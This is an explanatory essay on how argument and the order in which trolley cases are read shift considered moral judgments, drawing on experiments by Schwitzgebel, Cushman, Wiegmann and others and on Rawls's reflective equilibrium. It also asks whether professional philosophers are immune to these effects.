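# How far argument and the order of cases change considered moral judgments

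## What is a considered moral judgment, and what could move it?

Philosophers and psychologists often study moral thought through short invented cases. They describe a situation, ask whether an action in it is right or wrong, and compare the answer with answers about similar situations. The best known are the trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, and intervening will kill one other person.

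Suppose Ruth reads a case called Switch, in which she can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. She judges that diverting it is fine. If she had first read Push, where the only way to save the five is to shove a man into the trolley's path, she would have condemned the shove and then the switch too. The cases themselves are the same in either order. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports roughly this pattern. People who read Push first tend to call both actions bad, while those who read Switch first often accept the switch and still reject the push.

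An order effect is a difference in judgment caused by the order in which people read the cases. A person can read a case for the first time only once, so researchers test for order effects by randomly assigning people to different orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), did this with about 1,400 people who held graduate degrees. Respondents rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 for "neither good nor bad". Switch averaged 3.2 among people who read it first and 4.2 among people who had just read a case like Push.

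Many philosophers treat verdicts like Ruth's as evidence, so a moral theory loses support if it approves of the shove. If the verdict depends on the order of the cases, part of that evidence reflects how the questionnaire was arranged. Other philosophers don't claim that such verdicts detect anything, but use them as material from which a person works out her own moral view. They worry that Ruth might have ended up with another view had she read the same pages in a different order.

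### Three trolley cases and a principle

In Switch, the person on the side track plays no part in the rescue, which would work just as well if the track were empty. In Push, the plan is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *How subtly do philosophers analyze*, adds the usual stipulation that your own body is too light to stop it, so you can't sacrifice yourself instead. Drop is the same as Push except that you stand at a distance and open a trapdoor under the hiker, so you never touch him.

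The standard explanation for approving of Switch and condemning Push is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense and illustrates it with two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a military target, foreseeing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second. They excuse a side effect only if the good end is important enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means, while milder versions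 only require a stronger justification for it.

In the trolley cases, the doctrine groups Drop with Push, since in both the hiker's death is the means of rescue. People's ratings only partly fit this grouping. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents gave average ratings of 3.7 for Switch, 4.5 for Drop and 5.3 for Push. They rated Drop worse than Switch, as one would expect from the doctrine, but they rated Push worse than Drop by about the same amount, and the main difference between those two cases is that in Push someone lays hands on the victim.

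### Rawls's conditions

Not every answer to a question about trolleys deserves a place in moral theory. The philosopher John Rawls, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), tried to say which ones do. He began with competent judges, meaning people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, listen to reasons and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. A judgment by such a person counts as considered if it meets seven conditions:

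1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the decision.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably one that is not especially hard and that ordinary life is likely to produce.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
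6. The verdict is stable: competent judges reach it in similar cases, at other times and in other places.
7. The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The last condition guards against circularity. Rawls wanted to test principles against judgments, so if Ruth condemns the push because she is applying the Doctrine of the Double Effect, her verdict can't count as evidence for the doctrine. Rawls concluded from the third condition that no judgment about a hypothetical case qualifies, so his 1951 rules exclude every trolley verdict, whether or not the order of cases affects it.

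Rawls relaxed this twenty years later in *A Theory of Justice*. Rini points out in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that he gave up the ban on hypothetical cases but still set aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up the rest of the 1971 version as ability, opportunity and desire: the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from the answer. The later account has no separate test of stability, but it makes sense to restore one for experiments, at least for stability within a single person. A considered judgment is then a moral judgment that someone makes attentively, with confidence and in good conditions, and that stays the same over time.

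Given this definition, one could reply to the order experiments that a verdict that changes with the order of cases was never a considered judgment, so the experiments recorded only first reactions. Rini defends a version of this reply, arguing that the findings are best interpreted as showing fleeting or uncertain responses. She concedes that it could fail because people may be bad at telling when they have reached a considered judgment, and may build theories on unstable reactions without noticing.

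Another problem with the reply is that a judgment can be stable over time and still depend on the order in which someone first met the cases. Ruth may have met Switch first in a college course, formed a view, and given the same confident answer every year since. Retesting her would show that her answer is stable, but not that she might have held the opposite view just as steadily if the course had taught the cases in reverse order.

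### How reflective equilibrium works

In Rawls's method, a person starts with considered judgments, then adjusts general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. This state of agreement is reflective equilibrium.

Ruth begins with two verdicts she is sure of, that she may divert the trolley in Switch and that she may not push the hiker in Push. She first tries the principle that she should do whatever saves the most lives, which fits Switch but conflicts with Push. Since she is surer of her verdict on Push than of the principle, she replaces the principle with the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which fits both cases. She then considers Drop. The doctrine implies that the trapdoor is as bad as the shove, but the trapdoor strikes her as less bad. She could add a second principle about physical contact, but on reflection she can't see why touching the man should matter.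 She changes her mind about Drop instead, and her judgments and her principle now agree.

If she stops here, she has mostly just made her existing views consistent, and her equilibrium is narrow. Wide reflective equilibrium, the kind Rawls cared about, also requires her to weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or other background theory. So she reads the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that our recoil from pushing someone off the footbridge is an evolved emotional response to killing at close quarters, which was already possible a million years ago, and that this history has no moral weight. If he convinces her, she withdraws her verdict on Push, the doctrine loses its main support, and the principle she rejected at the start becomes plausible again. If he does not, she keeps the doctrine. Either way, her judgments and principles can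 end up in agreement.

Critics of this method usually object to its starting points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that nobody had given a reason to believe a person's initial convictions, so the result might be a coherent fiction. Defenders reply that the justification lies in the process, which can discard any of those convictions. They make the same reply about order effects, arguing that a person who learns of the effect can compensate for it.

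Compensating is hard because even if Ruth learns that reading Push first would have made her stricter about Switch, she still doesn't know whether the stricter or the more lenient verdict is the distorted one. When a reader suggested explaining the effect to philosophers and letting them revise their answers, Schwitzgebel replied that this might well shrink the effect but could also enlarge it by strengthening their wish to look consistent. He added that even if the answers settled down, they might not track the truth.

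### Four things that can move a judgment

The simplest thing that could move a judgment is random fluctuation. Ruth might rate the switch 3 on Monday and 4 on Thursday, with no new information and no reason she could name. Schwitzgebel, who finds it odd to deny that Push is worse than Switch, admits in his 2013 post that his own judgment "swims around a bit". Researchers measure fluctuation by asking the same people the same question twice. They call the level of agreement between the answers the question's test-retest stability. If considered judgments fluctuated much, any single one would be weak evidence, though the errors would tend to cancel in the average of a large group. Fluctuation therefore can't explain the gap between 3.2 and 4.2, because it would have to push most of one large random group one way and most of the other group the other way.

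The order of cases pushes judgments in a consistent direction, so averaging over more people does not remove its effect. If order moved considered judgments, a person's settled view of a case would depend partly on which cases she happened to meet before it. That may be reasonable if an earlier case gave her new information or reasons, in which case the change is called an updating effect. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, later devised a version in which the bystander can also turn the trolley onto herself. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, reported that when people read that version first, the intuition that the bystander may sacrifice the one person disappears. Perhaps they have noticed that it is odd to sacrifice a stranger when one would refuse to sacrifice oneself. The worrying order effects are changes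 in judgment that the person would disown on learning what had caused them.

Wording can change a judgment even when the facts are the same. This is called a framing effect. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scenarios, 800 people face death from a disease. One program will save 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 43% of the non-philosophers chose the risky option when the first version they read used the word "saved", and 83% did when it used "die".

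The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these readers may not be inconsistent, because "200 will be saved" can mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should then have produced the same pattern in the second scenario each person saw, but the answers there moved toward an even split. If wording alone moved considered judgments, that would be harder to excuse than an order effect, because the reader would have no new case to learn from.

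Researchers report effects like these in percentage points or as Cohen's d. A percentage point is one point on a 0–100 scale, or a difference of one between two percentages, so the difference between 43% and 83% is 40 percentage points. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large, and the order effect on Switch had a d of 0.62.

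Unlike the other three, argument lets a person state what moved her and examine whether it should have. Thomson, for example, defended turning the trolley in 1976 and again in 1985, but in 2008 she argued that a bystander may not turn it. She changed her mind after decades, although she knew the problem as well as anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her new position suggests that people who think turning the trolley is permissible have not reflected enough.

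Reflective equilibrium requires people to change their minds when they meet a better argument. It would be troubling, though, if weak arguments worked as well as strong ones, or if people accepted whichever argument they heard first. People always encounter an argument in a particular wording and at some point in a sequence, so wording and order can also affect whether it persuades them.

### Where reflection might end

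Idealized reflection is the reflection a person would carry out with full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning. Its endpoint is the set of moral views the person would settle on, if they settled on any. Some philosophers give this endpoint great authority, including those who hold that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) finds this view attractive but troubled by indeterminacy, among other problems.

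The outcome is underdetermined if a person's starting views and the rules of reflection allow more than one endpoint. Ruth's case seemed underdetermined because she could settle on either the Doctrine of the Double Effect or saving the most lives, and the method gave her no basis for choosing between them. Path dependence is the more specific claim that the endpoint depends on the route, even when the starting views and available arguments are the same. Ruth's endpoint is path dependent if she would accept Singer's argument before adopting the doctrine but reject it afterwards. If she would have to pick whatever the order, the outcome is underdetermined but not path dependent.

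Path dependence could affect a whole discipline. Loop is a variant of Switch in which the side track curves back to the main line, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Philosophers widely approve of turning the trolley in Loop, although the one person's death now seems to be a means of saving the five. Michael Otsuka conjectured in 2008 that this approval may be a historical accident, because philosophers first encountered Loop alongside Switch. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, he reported showing undergraduates a footbridge case and then a looping one before they had seen Switch. In a show of hands, most of those willing to vote called turning the trolley impermissible. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion in a preliminary look at published papers.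 This evidence is too limited to settle the conjecture.

All of this concerns one person with several possible endpoints. It is much less surprising that different people might reach different endpoints, since they may begin from different convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as separate objections to reflective equilibrium. When people disagree, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends finding where their lines of reflection parted and asking who decided better at that point. If neither did, he is willing to say that two conflicting views are equally justified. Ruth can accept that about a neighbor who started from other convictions. It is less clear what she should think when she could have reached either view herself from the convictions she holds today.

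## How does the order of cases change moral judgments?

Experiments can help show whether someone like Ruth could have gone either way. Psychologists have mostly tested students and online volunteers, and they keep finding that people judge Switch more harshly after reading Push, but that reading Switch first does very little to improve their view of Push.

In 2008, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello asked people whether the actions in Switch and Push were morally acceptable. Of those who read Switch first, 94% accepted diverting the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had just read Push. Approval of the push barely differed between the two orders, at 46% and 48%. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, considered this result alongside several others and argued that researchers had overlooked a regularity in them.

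In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996), Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people a series of dilemmas, ordered either from the most acceptable action to the least or the reverse. People rated how much they agreed with acting in each dilemma, on a scale from −5 to +5. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that order mattered in a series of three trolley cases but had no major effect in two series that mixed different kinds of dilemma.

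Wiegmann and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings case by case. In one of the mixed series, Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases, in which a healthy person's death could save five dying people. The ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In the trolley series, order changed the ratings of Switch and of a case in which a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge, but not those of Push. The team made these comparisons after collecting the data, so the apparent pattern still needed a separate test.

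Lombrozo (2009), who was studying people's explicit moral commitments, also found that people judged Switch less permissible after Push than before it, but did not discuss the result further. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed that far fewer of his students approve of diverting the trolley if he first tells them about a surgeon who kills a healthy person for his organs. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, also cite an experiment on Loop by Liao and colleagues (2012) as a demonstration that a verdict on one case can carry over to the next. This gives some support to Otsuka's suspicion that philosophers approve of turning the trolley in Loop partly because they met Switch first.

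### Five cases in two orders

Wiegmann and colleagues ran their own test with fifty people at the University of Göttingen. In each case, a runaway train threatens three railway workers, and an employee named Karl can save them at the cost of one life. The researchers placed three other cases between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only a little from the ones next to it. These were Drop; Redirect, in which Karl stops the runaway with another train that has a person inside; and Run Over, in which he stops it with an empty train that kills someone on the way.

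Half the participants saw the cases in order from Push to Switch, and the other half saw them in reverse. After each case they rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), and they could not go back. Another hundred students had each rated a single case as a baseline.

| Case | Rated alone | Switch-first order | Push-first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
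| Drop | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave ratings close to the baseline throughout. People who started with Push rated every later case much lower, and 17 of the 25 disapproved of Switch, compared with 8 of 25 in the other group. Disapproval persisted more often than approval. Only three of the 20 people who first disapproved of Push went on to approve of Switch, while 11 of the 17 who first approved of Switch went on to disapprove of Push.

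Wiegmann and colleagues attributed the size of the effect to the small steps between cases, which made it hard to see any one case as fundamentally different from the last. A later experiment gives this some support. When Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, placed Push directly before Switch, the average for Switch fell from 4.02 to 3.28 on the same scale, about half as far as in Göttingen. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants were British internet users rather than German students. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the two-case version with 162 people online. Participants again judged Switch less favorably after Push, with a d of 0.60, and their judgments of Push again did not change with the order. The effect on Switch is almost exactly as large as the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman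 found among people with graduate degrees.

### Why does it work in one direction?

Kumar and Campbell think the natural explanation is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has condemned one way of killing one person to save several feels they should condemn the next. Kumar and Campbell therefore use order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions by comparing like cases. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that none of the experiments Kumar and Campbell rely on tested for that kind of reasoning, and that rival explanations are available. They add that Push moved ratings of Switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, a small effect if it is meant to explain how people came to reject slavery.

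The asymmetry is also hard to explain by a desire for consistency alone, since someone who has just approved of Switch should feel the same pressure to approve of Push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggested that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Parents explain to a child why it may not play with knives, but not why it may breathe. Someone who condemns Push may therefore think of a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply it to the next case, while someone who approves of Switch has no rule to carry over.

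Wiegmann and Okan tested this by making 36 students justify their verdict on Switch before judging the other cases, ending with Push. Their later ratings matched those of students who had given no reasons. In another experiment, some students began with a case in which one train threatens three people, another threatens one person, and there is only time to stop one of the trains. This should have made them think of the rule "save the greater number", but it made no detectable difference to their later ratings. As Wiegmann and Okan acknowledge, the rule against killing may simply be stronger than the rule to save the greater number. If so, these experiments are compatible with one-way consistency but don't support it.

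Lanteri and colleagues favored an emotional explanation. They suggested that the strong aversion Push provokes might linger and make the next judgment harsher, whereas calm reasoning about numbers in Switch is too weak to overcome the aversion that Push then triggers. Wiegmann and Okan tested whether other upsetting material would have the same effect. Before rating Switch, some participants read about a brother and sister who sleep together, and others read a news report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in an online game. Neither story lowered the rating of Switch, so a bad feeling is not enough to produce the effect.

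Mihailov and colleagues removed the physical contact instead, by pairing Switch with Drop. The gap between ratings of the two cases was still larger when Switch came first (d = 0.52, against 0.24 when Drop came first), although order didn't significantly change the ratings of either case on its own. They attribute the weaker effect to people rating Drop and Switch more alike to begin with, which leaves less room for one judgment to influence the other, though it could also be taken as evidence that emotion plays a role.

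### Two paths or one

Wiegmann and Waldmann look at how people picture the causes in each case. In Switch, turning the trolley separately causes the rescue and the death, so a reader can concentrate on either. In Push, the shove leads to the rescue only through the man's death, so a reader can't connect the two without thinking about the death.

They compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing of a fork-like object. Most people see four prongs, but those who have just looked at a similar, unambiguous drawing see three. Someone who reads Switch on its own mostly notices the rescue. Someone who reads Push first focuses on the killing, and then notices that Switch also contains a path from the action to a death. Reading Switch first has no comparable effect on Push, because every path to the rescue in Push includes the death.

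To test this account against an explanation based on emotion, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a reversed version of Push. Three people are standing on the track, and their bodies would stop the trolley before it reached a single person further along. The only way to save the three is to shove them off the track, so that the trolley runs on and kills the one. The rescue comes before the death, so a reader tracing events from the shove to the death must pass through the rescue. If Wiegmann and Waldmann are right, neither this case nor Push should affect judgments of the other, whereas an aversion left over from Push should make people judge the reversed case more harshly too. Mihailov and colleagues report that the experiment found no order effect between the two cases, but they warn against resting a strong conclusion on one example.

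Mihailov and colleagues' own results were harder to explain with the causal account. They asked 311 people whether someone should break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing a cup at a toy truck. These cases have the same causal structure as Switch and Push, but this time each case affected judgments of the other. Diverting the train seemed worse after the throwing case, and throwing the cup seemed better after the diverting case. The researchers call this two-way effect a puzzle. They suspect that people care less about causal paths when no person is at stake, but they came to that idea after seeing the data.

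Wiegmann and Okan also report a result that is awkward for the causal account, from a version of Push in which killing the man saves nobody. People who had read this version rated Switch 4.26, close to the 4.40 given by people who read Switch alone, while versions in which his death saved three or a hundred people lowered the rating. A pointless killing surely draws attention to killing, so on the causal account one might have expected it to lower the rating at least as much. Wiegmann and Okan infer that a case can affect Switch only if it trades some lives against others. Perhaps readers don't see a pointless killing as the same kind of problem.

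### Judgments that move apart

In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) tested order effects with legal decisions instead of trolley cases. In their first study, people played a judge deciding whether a patient who wants to die may end his life on hospital premises so that others can receive his organs. The results followed the pattern familiar from trolley cases. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of those who read his case first allowed it, compared with 39% of those who first read about a patient with depression. Most people refused the patient with depression in either order.

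In their second study, people read about a murder trial involving three starving sailors adrift in a lifeboat. In one version, the captain and the mate kill the sleeping apprentice and eat him. In the other, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. People who had already read the version with the lots rated the killing of the apprentice as less reasonable than people who read the apprentice version first, with averages of 36 and 52 out of 100. A further experiment with 300 people reproduced the shift.

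Here the second judgment moved away from the first, the opposite of what we'd expect if people were trying to be consistent. Reading about the lots may have made people realize the sailors had a fairer option. But when Troop and Lagnado had the prosecutor mention that option in a short, neutral speech, the ratings barely changed, and letting people discuss the case in small juries didn't make them harsher either.

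The lifeboat cases are also an exception to the rule that condemnation stays fixed while approval shifts, because the rating that moved was for the killing people condemned. Perhaps the less settled judgment is the one that moves. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, similarly found that the order of questions within a single case affected how much punishment people thought an act deserved, but not how wrong they thought it was. They attributed this to the punishment question being more ambiguous. That is plausible, but it explains little unless researchers can measure how settled a judgment is before they see whether it moves.

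### What Ruth could learn from Push

Whatever the mechanism, the change might be reasonable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two effects that experimenters tend to conflate. Updating effects occur when people answer after each case and may have learned something from the one before. Genuine ordering effects occur when people answer only after seeing every case and the sequence still affects their answers. Because this distinction depends only on when people answer, an updating effect could still be a mistake, but Horne and Livengood argue that it is not by itself a reason to distrust the judgment.

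Suppose Ruth has never thought about trolleys and is torn between two principles. The first is to save the greater number, which permits acting in both Switch and Push. The second is never to kill an innocent person, which forbids acting in either case. She starts with odds of 1 to 1 and treats her reaction to each case as evidence. Diverting the trolley seems fine to her. She thinks this reaction is three times as likely if the greater-number principle is correct, so reading Switch multiplies the odds of that principle by 3. Shoving the man seems plainly wrong to her. She thinks this reaction is twelve times as likely if the no-killing principle is correct, so reading Push divides the odds of the greater-number principle by 12.

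If Ruth reads Switch first, her odds become 3 to 1, and she is 75% confident that diverting the trolley is permissible. If she reads Push first, her odds fall to 1 to 12. Switch then raises them to 3 to 12, or 1 to 4, so she is only 20% confident when she answers Switch. An experimenter would report a difference of 55 percentage points between the two orders, even though Ruth reasons correctly in both.

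The 75% is the opinion of someone who hasn't yet heard of Push. Once she reads Push and goes back to Switch, her odds are also 3 to 12, or the same 20%. The results must match because 1 × 3 ÷ 12 equals 1 ÷ 12 × 3. This property of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is called order independence. Sarnoff (2025) notes in *The Structure of Sequential Updating* that it has been the main focus of research on how people update their beliefs over time.

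The example also reproduces most of the asymmetry. Ruth's confidence that pushing the man is permissible is 8% if she reads Push first and 20% if she reads it second, a difference of 12 points, compared with 55 for Switch. Her reaction to Push is so strong that reading Switch first has little effect on it. Reading Push after Switch changes her mind about Switch, but by then the experimenter has already recorded her answer. Rehren and Blunden mention a 2013 study by Horne, Powell and Spino that explains the order effect between Switch and Push similarly, as lopsided updating on new evidence.

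All this assumes that Ruth's two principles treat the cases alike. If she also gave some weight to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, she could infer much less about the switch from condemning the push, because the doctrine forbids the push and can permit the switch. So whether Push should lower her opinion of Switch depends on whether she has thought of a difference between them and how seriously she takes it. Wiegmann and colleagues count the order of cases as morally irrelevant, on the grounds that virtually no philosopher would say otherwise. The order itself does seem irrelevant, but Ruth may still learn something relevant from the case that comes first.

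Order independence has exceptions. Horne and Livengood discuss evidence whose order is itself informative, such as a smile that turns into a frown rather than the reverse. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) treats each question as a small experiment in which respondents reflect on their own beliefs, and order effects appear in that model even though the respondents follow Bayes' rule. A difference that remained after both cases would therefore not prove that Ruth had made an error, although it is hard to see how she could learn anything about trolleys from the order of two printed stories.

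### Which experiments can tell the difference?

Most of the experiments on Push and Switch can't distinguish learning from the effect of order alone. Wiegmann, Mihailov, Troop and their colleagues took an answer after each case and compared first answers with second ones. Ruth's answers would differ because she had learned, but order alone could produce the same difference in someone else. The Göttingen program prevented people from changing earlier ratings, and Wiegmann and colleagues concede that the results might have been different if people hadn't had to judge each case immediately. Their baseline group can't separate the two explanations either, since people who read only one case had no earlier case to learn from.

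In Göttingen, people who read Switch first rated it 4.08 and then condemned the push, while people who read the same five cases in reverse rated Switch 2.68. Asking the Switch-first group to rate it again at the end would help test whether learning explains this gap. If it does, their second rating should fall to about 2.68. If the rating stayed around 4, the two groups would hold different opinions on the same evidence.

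Even then, some people might stand by their first answer because they don't want to look fickle. A cleaner design has everyone read all the cases before answering any questions. The questions should then appear together or in an order unrelated to the reading order. Otherwise, the order of the questions has effects of its own. Asking about a general principle at the end of the survey also meets Horne and Livengood's standard. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers such a question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect.

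Asking people whether an earlier case influenced them is less useful. In the lifeboat study, 61% said it had not, but Troop and Lagnado found that 31% of that group gave different verdicts in the two cases. These people could have done so because of the order or just because the facts differed.

Distraction can also help show whether people learn something from the first case or only shift their attention briefly, because a lesson should survive distraction better. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015) reports an experiment that placed an unrelated, non-moral item between the two trolley cases and found no order effect. This suggests a brief shift of attention, but one null result is weak evidence, and an experiment that Horne and Livengood describe suggests the opposite. Horne and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a moral belief, read the organ-transplant case,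 and then rate the belief again. The belief was listed among many others and the transplant case was hidden among other dilemmas, so people could hardly have remembered their first rating and adjusted it to fit. Their agreement still changed, as one would expect if they had learned something from the case.

Researchers can also test people who have known both cases for years. Reading Push again gives them no new information, so if they then rate Switch lower, it would be hard to explain the drop as updating.

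## Are professional philosophers less affected by order?

Professional philosophers are the obvious people to test, since most of them have known Push and Switch for years. Their verdicts also matter more to moral theory than those of students and online volunteers, because philosophers build theories from their own verdicts and each other's. When the order experiments appeared, several philosophers replied that psychologists had tested the wrong people. This reply, called the expertise defense, holds that findings about lay people's intuitions do not carry over to trained philosophers.

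The usual defense of philosophers' intuitions is an analogy with mathematics. Lay people have poor intuitions about infinity, but nobody distrusts mathematicians because of that. Philosophers may likewise have learned to spot ambiguity in a case and to tell which details matter. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this defense works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better, and that experiments can test both claims.

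How much better philosophers are at judging cases depends on the kind of expertise they have. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes mastery from immunity. Mastery is what chess players have, and a typical international master loses fewer than 1% of games against an average club player. A philosopher with immunity, which is more modest, might reach much the same verdicts as anyone else but would be less swayed by order or wording. The expertise defense requires only immunity, but Horvath doubts that philosophers have even that. Chess players learn quickly and clearly when they have misjudged a position, whereas nobody tells a philosopher that she condemned diverting a trolley because she had just read about pushing someone in front of it. He also cites a study in which chess masters showed order effects when solving problems and grandmasters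 did not, so immunity may come only with very high mastery.

Rini adds that philosophers could have ordinary intuitions and still use them better than other people. They might recognize their less reliable reactions and discard them before building a theory. To test this, researchers have to look at the principles philosophers endorse as well as their verdicts on cases.

### Three types of case

For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, people with an advanced degree in another field, and people with no advanced degree. While the study was still in preparation, Cushman and Greene (2011) reported in *The Philosopher in the Theater* that it included about 280 philosophers.

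Some of the cases resembled Push and Switch. Others concerned moral luck, where two people do the same thing, such as driving drunk, but only one kills somebody. A third type contrasted actions with omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him your own. The researchers varied the order within each pair and checked how often people gave both cases the same score for moral goodness or badness (an equivalence rating).

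Among the philosophers, 54% rated the Push-type and Switch-type cases alike when Switch came first, and 73% did so when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for the other academics, 53% and 68% for people without advanced degrees, and 50% and 75% for philosophers with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics. Across all three types of case, the order effects were about as large for philosophers as for non-philosophers.

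The order of the cases shouldn't affect the judgments of a philosopher with a settled theory. If she accepts the Doctrine of the Double Effect, she should always rate Push worse, and if she thinks only the number of deaths matters, she should always rate the two cases alike. Yet Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, recalled that ethicists who leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, had tended to show larger order effects than those who leaned toward its rivals.

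### Did order change their principles too?

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing someone as a means of saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing someone as a side effect. They counted "worse" as endorsing the Doctrine of the Double Effect.

Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Everyone had read the same cases before being asked about the doctrine, so the gap can't come from information that only one group had.

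The gap was much larger when the researchers also took account of the order of the moral luck cases. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when both pairs of cases were arranged to encourage different ratings, compared with 28% when both were arranged to encourage equal ratings. Among the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

These larger figures need more caution than the 62% and 46%. The doctrine has nothing to do with moral luck, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect whether philosophers endorsed it. They suggest that the order of the two pairs together changed how willing philosophers were to accept any principle that treats similar-looking cases differently. Each figure also comes from only part of the sample, and among the ethics PhDs even a gap of 33 points was barely statistically significant.

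Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill in such cases is largely skill at finding principles to justify verdicts that order has already influenced. Order did not affect non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine in this way, perhaps because many of them saw no connection between an abstract principle and stories they had read much earlier. Philosophers saw the connection and adjusted their principle to match their verdicts.

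One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, Jeremy Pierce, objected that some philosophers recommend this method of starting from judgments about cases and looking for the principle behind them. It is also one of the steps in reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that someone might arrive at a true principle this way, but he worried that the verdicts had shifted for a reason the philosophers themselves would reject. If so, the method carries the distortion from the verdicts into the theory, and the more consistent the philosopher is, the more thoroughly it does so.

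Cushman and Greene took the results as evidence against a more hopeful possibility, that philosophers have ordinary intuitions but are unusually good at sorting the sound ones from the rest. However, they were writing before anyone had tried to replicate the order effect on views about the doctrine, and the 2012 study's other results were mixed. The order of the cases also affected philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck but not on one about actions and omissions, while the reverse was true of non-philosophers.

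### A larger study with more time to think

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman published the larger study, in which the average rating of Switch was 3.2 or 4.2 depending on its position. They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments across the United States, excluding departments they had contacted before. They received answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94% had doctorates and 104 were professors specializing in ethics.

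Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. Half first read instructions to consider arguments for and against their initial reaction, and to imagine how they would respond to variants of the case or to other descriptions of it. These respondents also had to wait 15 seconds after each case before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case and 66 on the second, about twice as long as the others.

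Of all the respondents who read Push and Switch, 24% rated them alike when Switch came first and 45% did so when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did. The instructions to reflect made people less likely to rate their two cases alike (39% did, compared with 54% of the rest), but did not detectably reduce the effect of order. A minute and a half is much less time than a philosopher would give a case in her own work, so this tests only brief reflection.

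With the Push and Drop versions combined, philosophers specializing in ethics went from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, while all other philosophers went from 42% to 52%. The ethicists' larger shift may well be due to chance, because it rests on 99 people and is one of eleven comparisons that Schwitzgebel and Cushman made among subgroups of philosophers. Still, it does not support the idea that specializing in ethics protects people from order effects.

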